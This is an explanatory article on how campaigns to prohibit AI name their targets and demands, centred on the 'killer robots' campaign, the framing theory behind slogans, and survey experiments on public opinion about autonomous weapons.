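# Names and slogans in campaigns to prohibit AI: "killer robots", "extinction risk", "red lines", "ban superintelligence" and "freeze"

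## What a campaign name does and how its effect is measured

Since 2012, several campaigns have asked governments to prohibit some kind of artificial intelligence (AI). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which a group of non-governmental organisations formed that year, wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. Two open letters in 2023 addressed AI in general. One asked laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems, and the other warned that AI might cause human extinction. Later campaigns called for "red lines" (limits on AI that nobody may cross whatever the benefit), for a ban on superintelligence (AI that would greatly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks) and, in late 2026, for a freeze.

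Each of these campaigns had to choose a few words for what it opposed and a few more for what it wanted done. Many people who hear those words will never read the policy paper behind them, so the choice plausibly matters. It is harder to establish how much it matters, and for what, because a name may get wide press coverage without changing public opinion, or poll well without attracting influential supporters.

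### Symbols and frames

The idea that a few words can carry a whole political argument goes back at least to the linguist and anthropologist Edward Sapir, who divided symbols into two types in *Symbolism* (1934). Referential symbols are efficient ways to refer to something, and Sapir's nearly pure example is the ticking of a telegraph. Condensation symbols give people an outlet for emotion, often without their noticing it. His pure example, from psychoanalysis, is an obsessive patient's washing ritual. Most symbols in practice mix the two, including slogans, which appear only to refer to something but which people come to use as emotional rituals. Sapir saw "peculiar potency and even danger" in the strongest mixtures, because people then mistake their feelings for plain reference.

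Although the psychoanalysis is now dated, the distinction has lasted, largely because the political scientist Murray Edelman adopted it. *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (Edelman, 1985), first published in the 1960s, treats politics as a process that shapes what people want, fear and regard as possible. Political writers have since used "condensation symbol" to mean a short phrase or image that stands for a set of facts, feelings and judgments.

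Edelman (1974), in *Language and Social Problems*, proposed that people hold linked beliefs about a public problem's cause, who deserves blame, who is competent to deal with it and what would help, so that mentioning one brings the others to mind. Edelman's example is "training programs" for the unemployed. Anyone who lets the phrase go unchallenged has partly accepted that people lack work because they lack skills, that training supplies the skills, and that jobs are waiting for those who finish. Edelman also thought that implying a belief in passing works better than stating it openly, since a politician who refers to "the welfare problem" doesn't invite counterexamples the way one who declares that the poor are lazy does.

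A year later Edelman (1975), in *The Creation of Political Beliefs Through Categorization*, added that people who name a problem usually believe they are reporting what any observer would see, rather than choosing a category. Each category brings its own remedy. For example, liberals class workers who turn up drunk as people in need of therapy, conservatives class them as people in need of punishment, and an American government task force classed them as victims of stultifying jobs.

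Neither paper measures an effect. Edelman argues from examples, and a reader can accept that the phrase "training programs" carries assumptions but doubt that it ever changed anyone's mind. In *Symbolic Policy* (2024), a book on how European governments used symbols during emergencies, Boussaguet and Faucher concede that such effects are hard to demonstrate because a symbol's meaning depends on its context. They also explain that symbols can fail when the intended audience misses the meaning or a third party reads in a different one. A campaigner may use "killer robots" with civilian deaths in mind, for example, while a listener thinks of a film.

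The standard account of campaigns is *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), a study of activist networks that work across countries, by the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink. The main tactics it lists include supplying information, enlisting powerful actors to apply pressure, holding governments to their promises, and "symbolic politics", which means using symbols, actions or stories to make sense of a situation for an audience that is often far away. One of its cases is the renaming of "female circumcision". Outsiders mostly used that term until the 1970s, and it associated the practice with male circumcision, a private medical or religious matter. Activists began to say "female genital mutilation", which classed it as violence against women, and the practice became an international issue. The case suggests that a name can matter, but the women's movement was growing at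 the same time, so the effect of the new term cannot be isolated.

The second tool is the frame. Most later work cites the definition in *Framing* (Entman 1993). To frame something is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient in a text, so as to promote a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. Salient means noticeable, meaningful or memorable to the audience. In practice, salience is how readily something comes to mind when people judge the issue. One example is the "cold war" frame in American news, in which certain foreign events, such as civil wars, were the problem, communist rebels were the cause, the rebels were judged to be atheist aggressors, and the remedy was American support for the other side. A text need not contain all four parts, and a frame's presence in a text does not guarantee an effect, because salience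 also depends on what readers already believe.

Frames also leave things out. Entman notes that before the 1991 Gulf War, American news offered two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait: war soon, or sanctions first with war probably later. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait got little coverage and so won few supporters. A campaign that focuses debate on whether to ban a technology attempts something similar on a small scale, because people then overlook licensing and liability rules.

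Researchers distinguish two kinds of framing, and interpreting nearly any test of a campaign name depends on knowing which kind it used. Equivalence framing gives the same facts in different words. In the classic experiment, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When told that the first programme would "save" 200 people for certain, 72 percent chose it over a gamble with the same expected result, but only 22 percent did when told that 400 would "die" under it. Emphasis framing stresses different facts. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) gives the example of homelessness, which a politician can present as a wrong done to children or as a cost to the emergency services. About nine in ten frames in political framing experiments are emphasis frames.

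The fifty-point swing in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment is a poor guide to what a slogan can achieve, because their subjects considered an invented disease, had no prior opinion and faced a choice in which only the wording differed. Campaign names seldom differ only in wording. "Killer robots" and "lethal autonomous weapons systems", the phrase in United Nations documents, are nearly equivalent because both refer to roughly the same machines. Warnings about extinction and about lost jobs are emphasis frames, which stress different harms. "Pause" and "ban" are different demands, and a person who supports one and rejects the other may have a view about policy that no rewording would change.

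Brugman reports the objection that even the choice between logically equivalent phrases reveals something about the speaker, since someone who says that two-thirds of voters support a policy probably supports it too. The same must hold for names. Someone who says "killer robots" at a meeting of arms-control officials shows which side they are on before making an argument, and whether that helps depends on who is listening.

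### The parts of a name

"Stop Killer Robots" shows four parts that a campaign name can have. The target word, which tells people what the campaign opposes, is "killer robots". The demand word, which tells them what someone should do about it, is "stop". The implied harm is killing, and because it is part of the target word, anyone who names the target also mentions the harm. The implied culprit is the robot. The name leaves out the minister who orders the weapon, the firm that builds it and the officer who switches it on, even though a treaty would bind governments.

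These parts line up fairly well with Entman's. Harm defines the problem, the culprit is the cause, "killer" supplies the moral judgment and "stop" is the remedy. Brugman summarises a similar scheme from social-movement research, in which diagnostic frames attribute blame, prognostic frames propose a solution and motivational frames give people a reason to act together. "Stop Killer Robots" has a full diagnosis but little prognosis, because it does not specify whether governments should stop research, production, sale or use, or how autonomous a weapon must be to count as a killer robot. Such open wording, called strategic ambiguity, can be useful because it lets people who disagree on details, such as a pacifist and a retired general, support the same campaign, at least until those details have to be settled in a treaty.

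In "ban superintelligence", the demand is blunt, but the word "superintelligence" doesn't refer to any harm and may even sound attractive to a newcomer. A campaign with such a name has to explain the danger separately. Because names can differ in both demand and target, a test that compares two whole names can't show which part caused a difference in their effects. To find the cause, a researcher has to vary the demand and the target one at a time, holding the other fixed.

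### Four functions of a name

The most obvious effect a name can have is to change opinions, as when someone who had no objection to autonomous weapons hears them called "killer robots" and begins to object. Researchers use surveys to test for this effect more than any other, which is probably why people tend to treat it as the only effect a name has.

Raising an issue's salience is different from changing opinions about it. Someone may have always opposed killer robots without thinking about them, but after a year of headlines the subject comes to mind when they decide how to vote. The same opinion then has more political weight. Edelman expected categories to influence which public issues get attention in this way. News coverage, searches, or answers to an open question about the country's most important problems would be evidence of this effect. A poll that asks directly about killer robots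 can't measure it, because the question itself brings them to mind.

Making a value more salient can change the opinion people express. Entman cites research on attitudes to AIDS in which a majority supported the rights of patients when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Presumably most respondents valued both throughout. The wording changed which value they had in mind when they answered. How long that effect lasts after the interview is a separate question.

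Campaigns also use a name to recruit allies, a small audience of scientists, clergy, former officials and other organisations. Signatures are good evidence that the people who signed found the wording acceptable, but weak evidence of what the public thinks. Nor do they show that the name persuaded anyone to sign, since people also sign because a colleague asked or because they admire those who have already signed. A campaign could test the name's effect by sending two versions of a letter, differing only in the name, to randomly chosen halves of its address list and comparing the number of replies.

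The fourth function is to stigmatise a practice, so that those who engage in it feel obliged to deny it, excuse it or call it something else. This may happen without any change in mass opinion, since a national survey will not register a few hundred engineers refusing to work on a weapon or a pension fund selling its shares in the maker. Signs of stigma appear in procurement rules, company statements and the vocabulary of opponents, who use the campaign's words if they have to say "we do not build killer robots". Entman, following the sociologist William Gamson, uses the term "affirmative action" to illustrate the last stage of the process, when a label is so generally accepted that a speaker who avoids it risks losing credibility or not being understood.

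A name that succeeds at one of the four may fail at another, and sometimes what helps with one hurts another. If nine in ten people already oppose a technology, no name can raise opposition by much, but a vivid one can still bring reporters to the press conference. The same vividness may put off the officials whose votes a treaty needs. Vague wording attracts signatures but gives legislators little to write into a bill.

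### What the tests can show

An ordinary poll puts one wording to everybody, so it estimates how many people agree with that wording at that time, but not how many would agree with another. It can also measure the wrong thing. In *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance*, the robot-ethics researchers Millar and Moon discuss a 2012 Washington Post and ABC News poll that asked Americans whether they approved of using "drone" aircraft against terrorist suspects overseas. The Post later ran the result under a headline about how Americans love drones. Millar and Moon reply that the public may just love eliminating terrorist suspects. They illustrate this with an invented question about whether the government should use "phased cyclotrons" to guard against terrorism. Respondents who have never heard of a phased cyclotron can easily answer it by reacting to the word "terrorism".

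Removing the purpose from the question creates a different problem. When people are asked about autonomous weapons with no explanation, they may draw on films, which Millar and Moon call "Terminator bias". They recommend briefly describing the technology and asking about its distinctive features, such as choosing targets without a human. That is sensible, though no description is wholly neutral. Entman illustrates the general difficulty with a hypothetical issue on which three framings produce 40, 50 and 60 percent approval. To say which figure is the public's real opinion, people would first have to agree on which framing is fairest, and that is usually what the two sides are disputing.

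A split-wording experiment gets around part of this. Researchers give respondents one of two wordings at random, so that the groups differ only by chance in age, politics and everything else, and they can credit a sufficiently large difference in answers to the words. How large is sufficient is a matter of arithmetic that press releases tend to skip. If shares p₁ and p₂ of two groups of sizes n₁ and n₂ say yes, the standard error of the difference, its typical error from chance alone, is

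√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ).

With 500 people per wording and answers near 50 percent, this is √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500) = √0.001, or about 3.2 percentage points. The 95 percent margin is 1.96 times as much, about 6.2 points. (Each group's own margin is 4.4 points. The difference has a larger one because both groups contribute error.)

If one name really is better by 4 points, enough to matter in a close referendum, an experiment with 500 people per wording has only about a one in four chance of finding a statistically significant difference. For a true effect of 3 points, the chance is about one in six. To detect a 4-point effect four times out of five, researchers would need roughly 2,450 people per wording, and usually more once the results are weighted. "No significant difference" in a survey of a thousand people therefore often means that the survey was too small to detect the kind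 of effect a name might plausibly have. That caution applies to the 2013 survey that compared "killer robots" with a drier phrase and found no difference. Small studies can also exaggerate effects. With 500 people per group, only differences above about 6 points are significant, so a true 4-point advantage that reaches significance will look at least 50% larger than it is.

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 1,936 American adults were surveyed in March 2020. All of them read a definition of AI, and they were divided into four groups of 469 to 504 people. One group read nothing else; a second also read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems; a third read that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity"; a fourth read both messages. Respondents then gave their views on developing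 AI, funding it and banning it altogether, which the researchers averaged into a score from 0 (hostile) to 4 (favourable).

The hopeful group averaged 2.59, the group with no message 2.50 and the frightened group 2.41. Only the difference between the hopeful and frightened groups was statistically significant, and it was small, about a sixth of a standard deviation. One sentence about the end of humanity did not detectably lower support for AI compared with no message. But the margin of error on that comparison, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.12 either way, so the data are consistent with anything from no effect to a drop of 0.2, which would still be modest on a scale of this length. Comparing a campaign's wording with its opponents' wording doubled the apparent effect here, but a comparison with plain wording is needed to show whether the campaign's own words have any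 effect.

Bingaman and colleagues also varied the pictures. Images of film villains had no clear effect by themselves, but text and image interacted: support was lowest, at 2.22, when the frightening sentence appeared with Skynet and Ultron, and highest, at 2.70, when the hopeful one appeared with Siri and Alexa. This would fit a theory of condensation symbols, in which words work through the pictures they call up. But the evidence is weak, because these are the two extremes of sixteen combinations with about 120 people in each, and extremes picked afterwards nearly always exaggerate. The researchers point out that a single exposure to one sentence is a weak treatment. A one-off survey doesn't reproduce the years over which a campaign repeats its name or the responses of its opponents.

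MaxDiff measures only how messages rank against each other. Respondents see a small set of messages, say four from a list of twenty, and pick the most and least compelling, then repeat this with other sets. The forced choice stops people from rating everything highly, and it ranks a long list cheaply, which is why the organisation Seismic could use it on AI messages. The usual model gives every message i a score uᵢ and sets the probability that a respondent picks it as best from a set to exp(uᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(uⱼ) over all messages j in the set. Adding the same number to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the scale has no zero, and even the top-ranked message may persuade nobody. Respondents also judge what sounds compelling, which may differ from what would persuade them, and a committed supporter's favourite counts as much as a waverer's unless the analyst separates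 the two groups.

In a dial test, members of a focus group turn a knob up or down while they listen to a speech or an advertisement, and the organisers track the average. The trace can show the phrase at which approval fell, which helps a speechwriter decide what to cut. It is weak evidence about a name, because the groups are small and seldom random samples, and everyone usually hears the same version. A two-word name is also over before most people have turned the knob, so the reading at "ban" may reflect their reaction to the previous sentence. In the discussion afterwards, one participant can lead the rest, as Entman warns of focus groups in general.

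## “Killer robots” and the tests of a campaign name, 2012 to 2026

Scientists and ethicists were uneasy about armed robots before anyone campaigned against them, and some founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009. The name "killer robots" became widely known in November 2012, when the advocacy group Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched publicly in April 2013 on the steps of Parliament in London. *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter?*, an openDemocracy article published later that year by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, counts more than 30 organisations in the coalition. By then Jody Williams, who won a Nobel Peace Prize for campaigning against landmines, had endorsed the campaign.

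Carpenter and Kevin Young later wrote on the political-science site Good Authority that campaigners used the name to attract public attention to a complicated subject. Editors seem to have liked it. Carpenter interviewed campaigners and attended their events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), and its bibliography lists an Economist piece headed "Terminator or Robocop?" and a Wall Street Journal report headed "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the United Nations". The campaign used the films too. In February 2014 Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch published a post on its website called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". None of this shows that a drier name would have got less coverage, because nobody ran the same campaign under one for comparison.

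The name "killer robots" emphasizes that a machine decides to kill. In that respect it is fair, because much of the legal and moral argument is about that feature. But the name also suggests a walking, humanlike machine, and existing weapons with autonomy in targeting can look nothing like one. The Israeli Harpy, for example, is a munition that flies around until it detects an enemy radar signal, then dives into the source. Once it has found a matching signal, the people who launched it can't call it off.

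Militaries also move toward autonomy gradually. Millar and Moon point out that engineers automate the steps leading up to a shot one by one, so it may be unclear when a weapon has become autonomous. Someone looking for a robot could easily miss an ordinary missile that needs slightly less supervision after each upgrade.

### Carpenter's test of the label

Critics soon objected to the name. Gregory McNeal, a law professor, wrote in Forbes in February 2013 that Human Rights Watch was using scare tactics to simplify complex legal, moral and technical questions. Others worried that a comic-book phrase would make it easy for officials to laugh the subject off. The label should raise opposition to the weapons if McNeal was right and lower it if the others were.

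Carpenter tested this with an online YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans from 10 to 12 May 2013, and gives the exact questions in *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons*. All respondents read that humans pilot drones remotely but that several nations are developing robotic weapons that can make targeting and firing decisions "without a human in the loop". Half then said how they felt about the trend toward using completely autonomous "robotic weapons" in war, while the other half answered the same question about "lethal robots".

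The next question asked whether respondents would support "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons" (the first half) or "the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" (the other half). Respondents in both halves read that the campaign wanted a global treaty requiring human involvement in all decisions to take human life.

Across both wordings, 55 percent opposed the weapons (39 percent strongly), 26 percent favoured them and 18 percent weren't sure. Fifty-three percent supported the campaign, 19 percent opposed it and 28 percent were unsure. Carpenter found that the label had "almost no effect" on either question, and the small differences were within the margin of error. The university's press release, *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013), quotes her conclusion that people are "scared by the idea of removing humans from the loop" and not just by the label.

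The published totals pool the two wordings, so they don't show the difference between them. YouGov's margin of error of 3.6 points is for the full sample, and the margin for comparing the two halves is about 7 points. If the observed difference was close to zero, the label probably didn't raise or lower opposition by 10 points, and it certainly doesn't explain why most respondents who had a view opposed the weapons. Carpenter's claim that campaigners were channelling public concern and not manufacturing it holds for most of the concern, but the survey was too small to show whether the name slightly helped or slightly hurt the campaign.

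The design also limited the effect the label could have. The question about the weapons used "lethal robots" instead of "killer robots", and Millar and Moon note that "lethal" can be a neutral word, as in "lethal dose". They add that in the other question "killer" appears inside the campaign's longer name, where it stands out less. That question also changed the demand word from "ban" to "stop" along with the target word, so the effects of the two changes could have cancelled out. Most importantly, everyone had just read a plain description of the weapons and the treaty, so the survey tested whether the name adds anything once somebody has explained the issue. People who skim a headline see the name without the explanation and might react differently.

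Carpenter also asked respondents to explain their views in their own words. Opponents most often said that machines can't match human judgment of a situation. Others mentioned accountability, empathy or malfunctions, and a significant number called the idea terrifying or repulsive. Carpenter reported in another article for Good Authority that supporters mostly wanted to protect American troops, and that almost none of them argued, as some academic defenders of the weapons do, that robots might commit fewer war crimes. Many of those who ticked "not sure" leaned towards caution in their explanations.

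Carpenter (2013), in *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons*, highlighted the military respondents because some opponents of the campaign had said that only the military should make such decisions. According to the press release, 73 percent of active-duty personnel opposed the weapons, as did 63 percent of veterans and 62 percent of people with family in the military. The active-duty figure is striking for campaigners to quote, but it could be far off, because a sample of 1,000 Americans normally includes only a handful of serving troops.

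### The science-fiction objection

A null result for the label doesn't fully rebut the complaint about scare tactics. Opponents of a ban could say that films had frightened respondents years before YouGov surveyed them, and that respondents pictured the Terminator whichever words they read. One of Carpenter's undecided respondents wrote that the weapons sounded like "the terminator in real life".

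Young and Carpenter examined this in a survey experiment, published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018 and summarised for Good Authority. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of hit films and series, including several with killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half the sample answered this before giving their views on autonomous weapons, and half afterwards. If thinking about such films makes people more hostile to the weapons, those asked about the films first should have been more hostile.

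Overall it wasn't, at least not to a statistically significant degree. Calling the weapons "killer robots" made no significant difference either. (This may not independently confirm the 2013 result. Young and Carpenter describe that result as an "earlier exploratory analysis", and both samples had 1,000 people, so the data could be the same.) But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, and their opposition was stronger still if they were asked the film questions first.

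Young and Carpenter conclude that killer-robot stories matter only to people deeply immersed in science fiction, and that most Americans object to the weapons themselves. The evidence for this is decent but limited. Nobody was assigned to watch films, so heavy viewers may differ from others in age, sex or interest in technology, and those differences could explain their views. The order of the questions was random, but its effect showed up only in a subgroup. The experiment also tested only the effect of being reminded of films. Respondents in both halves had presumably grown up surrounded by these films, so comparing the halves would not reveal any effect the films had on the whole population.

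The average could also be near zero if the name alarmed some people and struck others as silly. The result for science-fiction fans suggests that reactions vary, although these surveys didn't test whether the name puts any group off. It is also unclear how far American findings apply in other countries. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, surveyed people in France, India, Japan and the United States because earlier research hadn't established in any depth whether stories about such weapons resonate across countries.

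### Horowitz and the dispute about public conscience

Public opinion surveys are unusually important here because of the Martens clause, a passage in the laws of war under which humane principles and the "dictates of the public conscience" still protect people where treaties are silent. *Losing Humanity* invoked the clause, arguing that many people find it shocking to let machines decide to kill. If most of the public agrees, campaigners have something close to a legal argument as well as a political one.

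*Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz 2016) questioned how firm the opposition was. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist then at the University of Pennsylvania, asked one group a baseline question much like Carpenter's, about whether the United States should develop autonomous weapon systems. In this group, 48 percent were against, 38 percent in favour and 15 percent unsure. Other groups read the same description along with a purpose, which was either to protect American personnel on ships and bases from attack or to carry out attacks. For each purpose, some respondents were told that the weapons were more effective than the alternatives, and others that they were no more effective.

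Support for autonomous weapons rose when they appeared more necessary. Horowitz concluded that opposition was "contextual" and that it was too early to say that the weapons violate the public conscience.

Carpenter accepted that opinion could shift but rejected the inference about conscience. She argued that a question that gives reasons for a weapon will produce more support for it, and that all of Horowitz's reasons were on one side. No group read about dead civilians, malfunctions or wars that start more easily, although her own respondents had raised such worries unprompted. More fundamentally, she thought conscience concerns what people believe is moral, not what they believe is expedient. In a comment below Horowitz's reply, she wrote that his survey amounted to "asking people to turn their consciences off long enough to answer".

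Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, answered that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience directly. Carpenter had already shown that people started out opposed, and he suspected that a condition in which the weapons performed worse would raise opposition further, so he left it out. If people had stayed opposed after hearing about the weapons' advantages, that would have been especially strong evidence of deep opposition, but they did not stay opposed. Horowitz also argued that most people have no settled view on the subject, so their survey answers may not last once politicians and generals start to argue. Carpenter's questions also had a problem, because someone who dislikes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones whatever they think of autonomy.

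A longer version of Horowitz's reply adds that nothing in the Martens clause limits the public conscience to normative beliefs, and that it is hard to tell which beliefs are normative. For example, some people may value protecting civilians for moral reasons, and others because it makes a war look legitimate.

Carpenter and Horowitz mainly disagree about whether "public conscience" means people's first moral reaction or the judgment they would reach after hearing the arguments. More survey data won't settle this, because it is a question about how to read the clause. Their views of the facts were fairly close. Both found more opposition than support at the outset, and both thought that arguments could change it. Their experiments don't conflict either. Carpenter changed the words and kept the information roughly constant, which is close to an equivalence frame, while Horowitz changed the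 information, which had a more visible effect. Carpenter's objection still limits what we can conclude, because Horowitz showed how far favourable information can move people when nobody replies to it.

Millar and Moon doubted that adding a purpose to the question helps at all, partly because it can stir up moral emotions that affect the answer. In one experiment they cite, people who had just watched a bully beat up a teenager wanted a harsher punishment for an unrelated act of negligence than people who had watched abstract shapes. A question about enemies attacking American soldiers might similarly make respondents angry and so more willing to approve of any weapon used to strike back.

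Their other reason is that people readily treat robots as if they were alive. The researcher Kate Darling asked people to smash a small bug-like robot with a mallet, and they hesitated longer if they had first heard that it had a name and liked to play. Horowitz's questions described the weapon as protecting American personnel, which might make people more sympathetic to it in the same way.

In principle this applies to the campaign's language too, since "killer" could trigger a moral aversion to killing and "robot" could evoke a humanlike villain. Millar and Moon took Carpenter's null result as a sign that neither effect was large in her survey, which they thought was well designed. They also admitted that researchers had yet to confirm that such biases matter in real polls. They criticized Horowitz less severely than Carpenter did. They agreed that his choice of conditions was lopsided,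 but saw some value in telling people that autonomous weapons are more effective than every alternative, because that at least concerns a difference between these weapons and others.

Millar and Moon also describe a 2012 online study, by Moon and two colleagues, in which participants judged armed remote-controlled Predator drones and then fully autonomous ones. People who supported the remote-controlled drones gave practical reasons, such as keeping soldiers safe. When they then rejected the autonomous drones, they appealed instead to the principle that humans should always make life-and-death decisions. The study is only suggestive, because everyone answered the questions in the same order and the text introducing the remote-controlled drones was more flattering. But it fits Carpenter's view that many people object morally to autonomy in particular.

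### What the campaign's own polls asked

Carpenter had acknowledged that a claim about the world's conscience needs data from outside the United States. Human Rights Watch and its allies commissioned some from the polling company Ipsos. According to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 61 percent of 18,795 people opposed the weapons in 2018 and 22 percent supported them. Opposition was 52 percent in the United States and 60 percent in China. In Israel opinion was split at 41 percent each way, and in India 50 percent supported the weapons and 37 percent opposed them. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) reports that another Ipsos survey, in 28 countries in December 2020, found 62 percent opposed and 21 percent in favour.

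The 2018 poll question used the UN's term, "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and explained that these differ from current drones, where humans select the targets. The label "killer robots" appeared afterwards, when Human Rights Watch presented the findings to the public in *Poll shows strong opposition killer robots* (2019). This was sensible because the label helped the result get noticed, but nobody could fairly claim that it had influenced the answers.

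The polls also show no sign that the campaign made Americans more hostile to the weapons. Opposition was 55 percent a month after the launch in 2013 and 52 percent in 2018. Differences in wording and samples could hide a modest change in either direction, but if the name had been gradually persuading Americans, the polls should have shown some increase in opposition over five years. The name may still have kept attention on the issue or made it easier to recruit allies, which these polls don't measure.

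### Error, responsibility and dignity

A poll can't separate dislike of autonomy from dislike of war. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, got around this by asking people which of two ways of carrying out the same strike they would prefer. In June 2022 they gave 999 Americans a story about a UN-mandated force fighting the insurgent group Boko Haram in Nigeria. The commander has learned of a suspected training camp in a village and can send either a drone whose human pilot picks the target or one whose computer program does.

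In the control group, which read nothing more, only 7 percent chose the autonomous drone. Pacifism and concern for soldiers cannot explain this, because both options would kill people and both kept the UN troops out of danger. The result suggests that the aversion to autonomy itself is even stronger than Carpenter's survey indicated.

Four other groups read about the risk that each drone would mistake civilians for insurgents. When the risks were equal, the odds of choosing the autonomous drone doubled. When the remote-controlled drone was modestly more likely to make this mistake, the odds were ten times higher than with equal risks. Starting from 7 percent, these ratios imply that very roughly 13 percent chose the autonomous drone in the first case and about 60 percent in the second. Making the autonomous drone much safer added little support, and a substantial minority still preferred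 the human pilot.

The rise from 7 to 13 percent suggests that some people assume autonomous drones make more mistakes unless told otherwise. A separate survey of 300 Americans supports this. On average, they put the risk of misidentification at around 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the remote-controlled one.

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka also tested two arguments that campaigners often make. One is that nobody can be held responsible when a machine kills the wrong person. Telling respondents that officers in the chain of command would answer for unlawful deaths made no significant difference to their choice. In another survey, of 1,037 people, 57 percent thought it would be harder to assign legal accountability for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but this belief didn't predict which drone they preferred.

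The other argument is that killing by algorithm violates human dignity. A month after the experiment, 836 of the original participants answered questions about dignity, including whether only humans should be allowed to kill other humans. Those who cared more about dignity were less likely to prefer the autonomous drone. This is only a correlation, and many of them seemed willing to set the concern aside once the autonomous drone was less likely to hit civilians. In the survey of 1,037, 71 percent saw no difference in dignity between the two drones, but 41 percent thought it less ethical to be killed by the computer program, so some respondents had moral objections that they didn't think of in terms of dignity.

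These results are hard to reconcile with the 2020 Ipsos poll, in which 66 percent of opponents agreed that letting machines decide to kill would "cross a moral line", 53 percent that the weapons would be unaccountable and 42 percent that they might malfunction. The moral reason was the most popular when people picked from a list, but in the experiment information about mistakes had the larger effect on what people chose. People may overstate how much principle matters to them. Or the experiment may have made it unusually easy to give up a principle, because it presented the lower risk to civilians as established from past operations. People would doubt a real government that made that claim.

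The difference matters for a campaign because "killer robot" can suggest either a machine that kills the wrong people or a machine that should not be killing anyone. If the public mainly hears the first meaning, support for a ban could collapse once the technology improves. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka therefore recommend that campaigners combine the two arguments, since warnings about errors may mobilise people effectively now but may not stay true.

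Most of these experiments used American respondents, often with terrorists or insurgents as the enemy, which may have inflated support. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, varying the risk of misidentification and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that information about risk had a similar effect in all four countries and that the type of enemy had no significant effect, though Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. Sensitivity to mistakes is therefore probably not limited to Americans.

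### Beyond killer robots

By 2026 armies were using AI for much more than choosing whom to kill. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany, Taiwan and the United States, to rate from 1 to 7 how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. These ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Ipsos collected the answers in January 2026.

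The fully autonomous lethal system came last in every country, but its average fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. This opposition looks far milder than the majorities against autonomous weapons in the earlier Ipsos polls. Opinion may have softened since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, where autonomous drones have become an important part of the fighting. The question was also gentler, because it described a defensive system and asked whether it was appropriate. The two sets of figures can't show which explanation is right.

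Jungherr and colleagues also found that believing AI benefits society was the strongest predictor of support, followed by hawkish views on the use of force. Principled opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to support for the six uses taken together (a standardised coefficient of −0.02), but had a clear negative relationship with support for the autonomous lethal system (−0.17).

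More surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI, including a possible threat to humanity's existence, were somewhat more supportive of its military use. They may have reasoned that their own country shouldn't leave a dangerous technology to others, though the survey can't confirm this. The finding gives reason to doubt that frightening people about AI will turn them against AI weapons.

"Killer robots" refers to the use of military AI that people in all nine countries liked least, so the campaign picked its target well. But their objection doesn't extend to other uses of military AI. American air strikes on Iran in 2026 reportedly relied on AI to select targets, and reports of civilian deaths followed. If officers approved those targets, the strikes involved no killer robots in the campaign's sense, and the name gives people little reason to object.

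## What diplomats said instead of “killer robots”

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and a few other arms. Their documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems". Campaigners say "killer robots" to the public and use drier language for delegates, sometimes on the same page. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) uses the slogan in its title, but its summary uses "autonomous weapons" and "a legally binding instrument". The website that carries Stop Killer Robots' *RevCon Press release Sat 21st* has issue pages with titles such as "Youth & killer robots", but its policy page calls for new law "to ensure human control over force".

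The slogan "killer robots" gets public attention, but a mandate for talks needs the consent of the governments that build the weapons, and they would be unlikely to agree to talks described that way. The slogan is also too vague for treaty lawyers. But when the public and diplomatic terms differ, someone who signs a petition against killer robots may not recognise what the campaign is asking for in Geneva, or notice when diplomats weaken those demands.

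### "Lethal autonomous weapons systems"

The official phrase dates from 2013, when the CCW's member states asked their chair to convene experts on "emerging technologies" in the area of these weapons. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met each year from 2014 to 2016, and states then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to continue the work. The cautious wording let a government take part without conceding that such weapons exist, that it owns any or that anything is wrong with them. This probably helped keep the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel in the talks.

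In 2023 states told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a list of voluntary guidelines. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing by the government of the Netherlands, which chaired the group, calls this "a carefully crafted formula". Its strategic ambiguity allowed both states that wanted a ban and states that wanted no new law to approve it, but they still disagreed when the mandate ran out in 2026.

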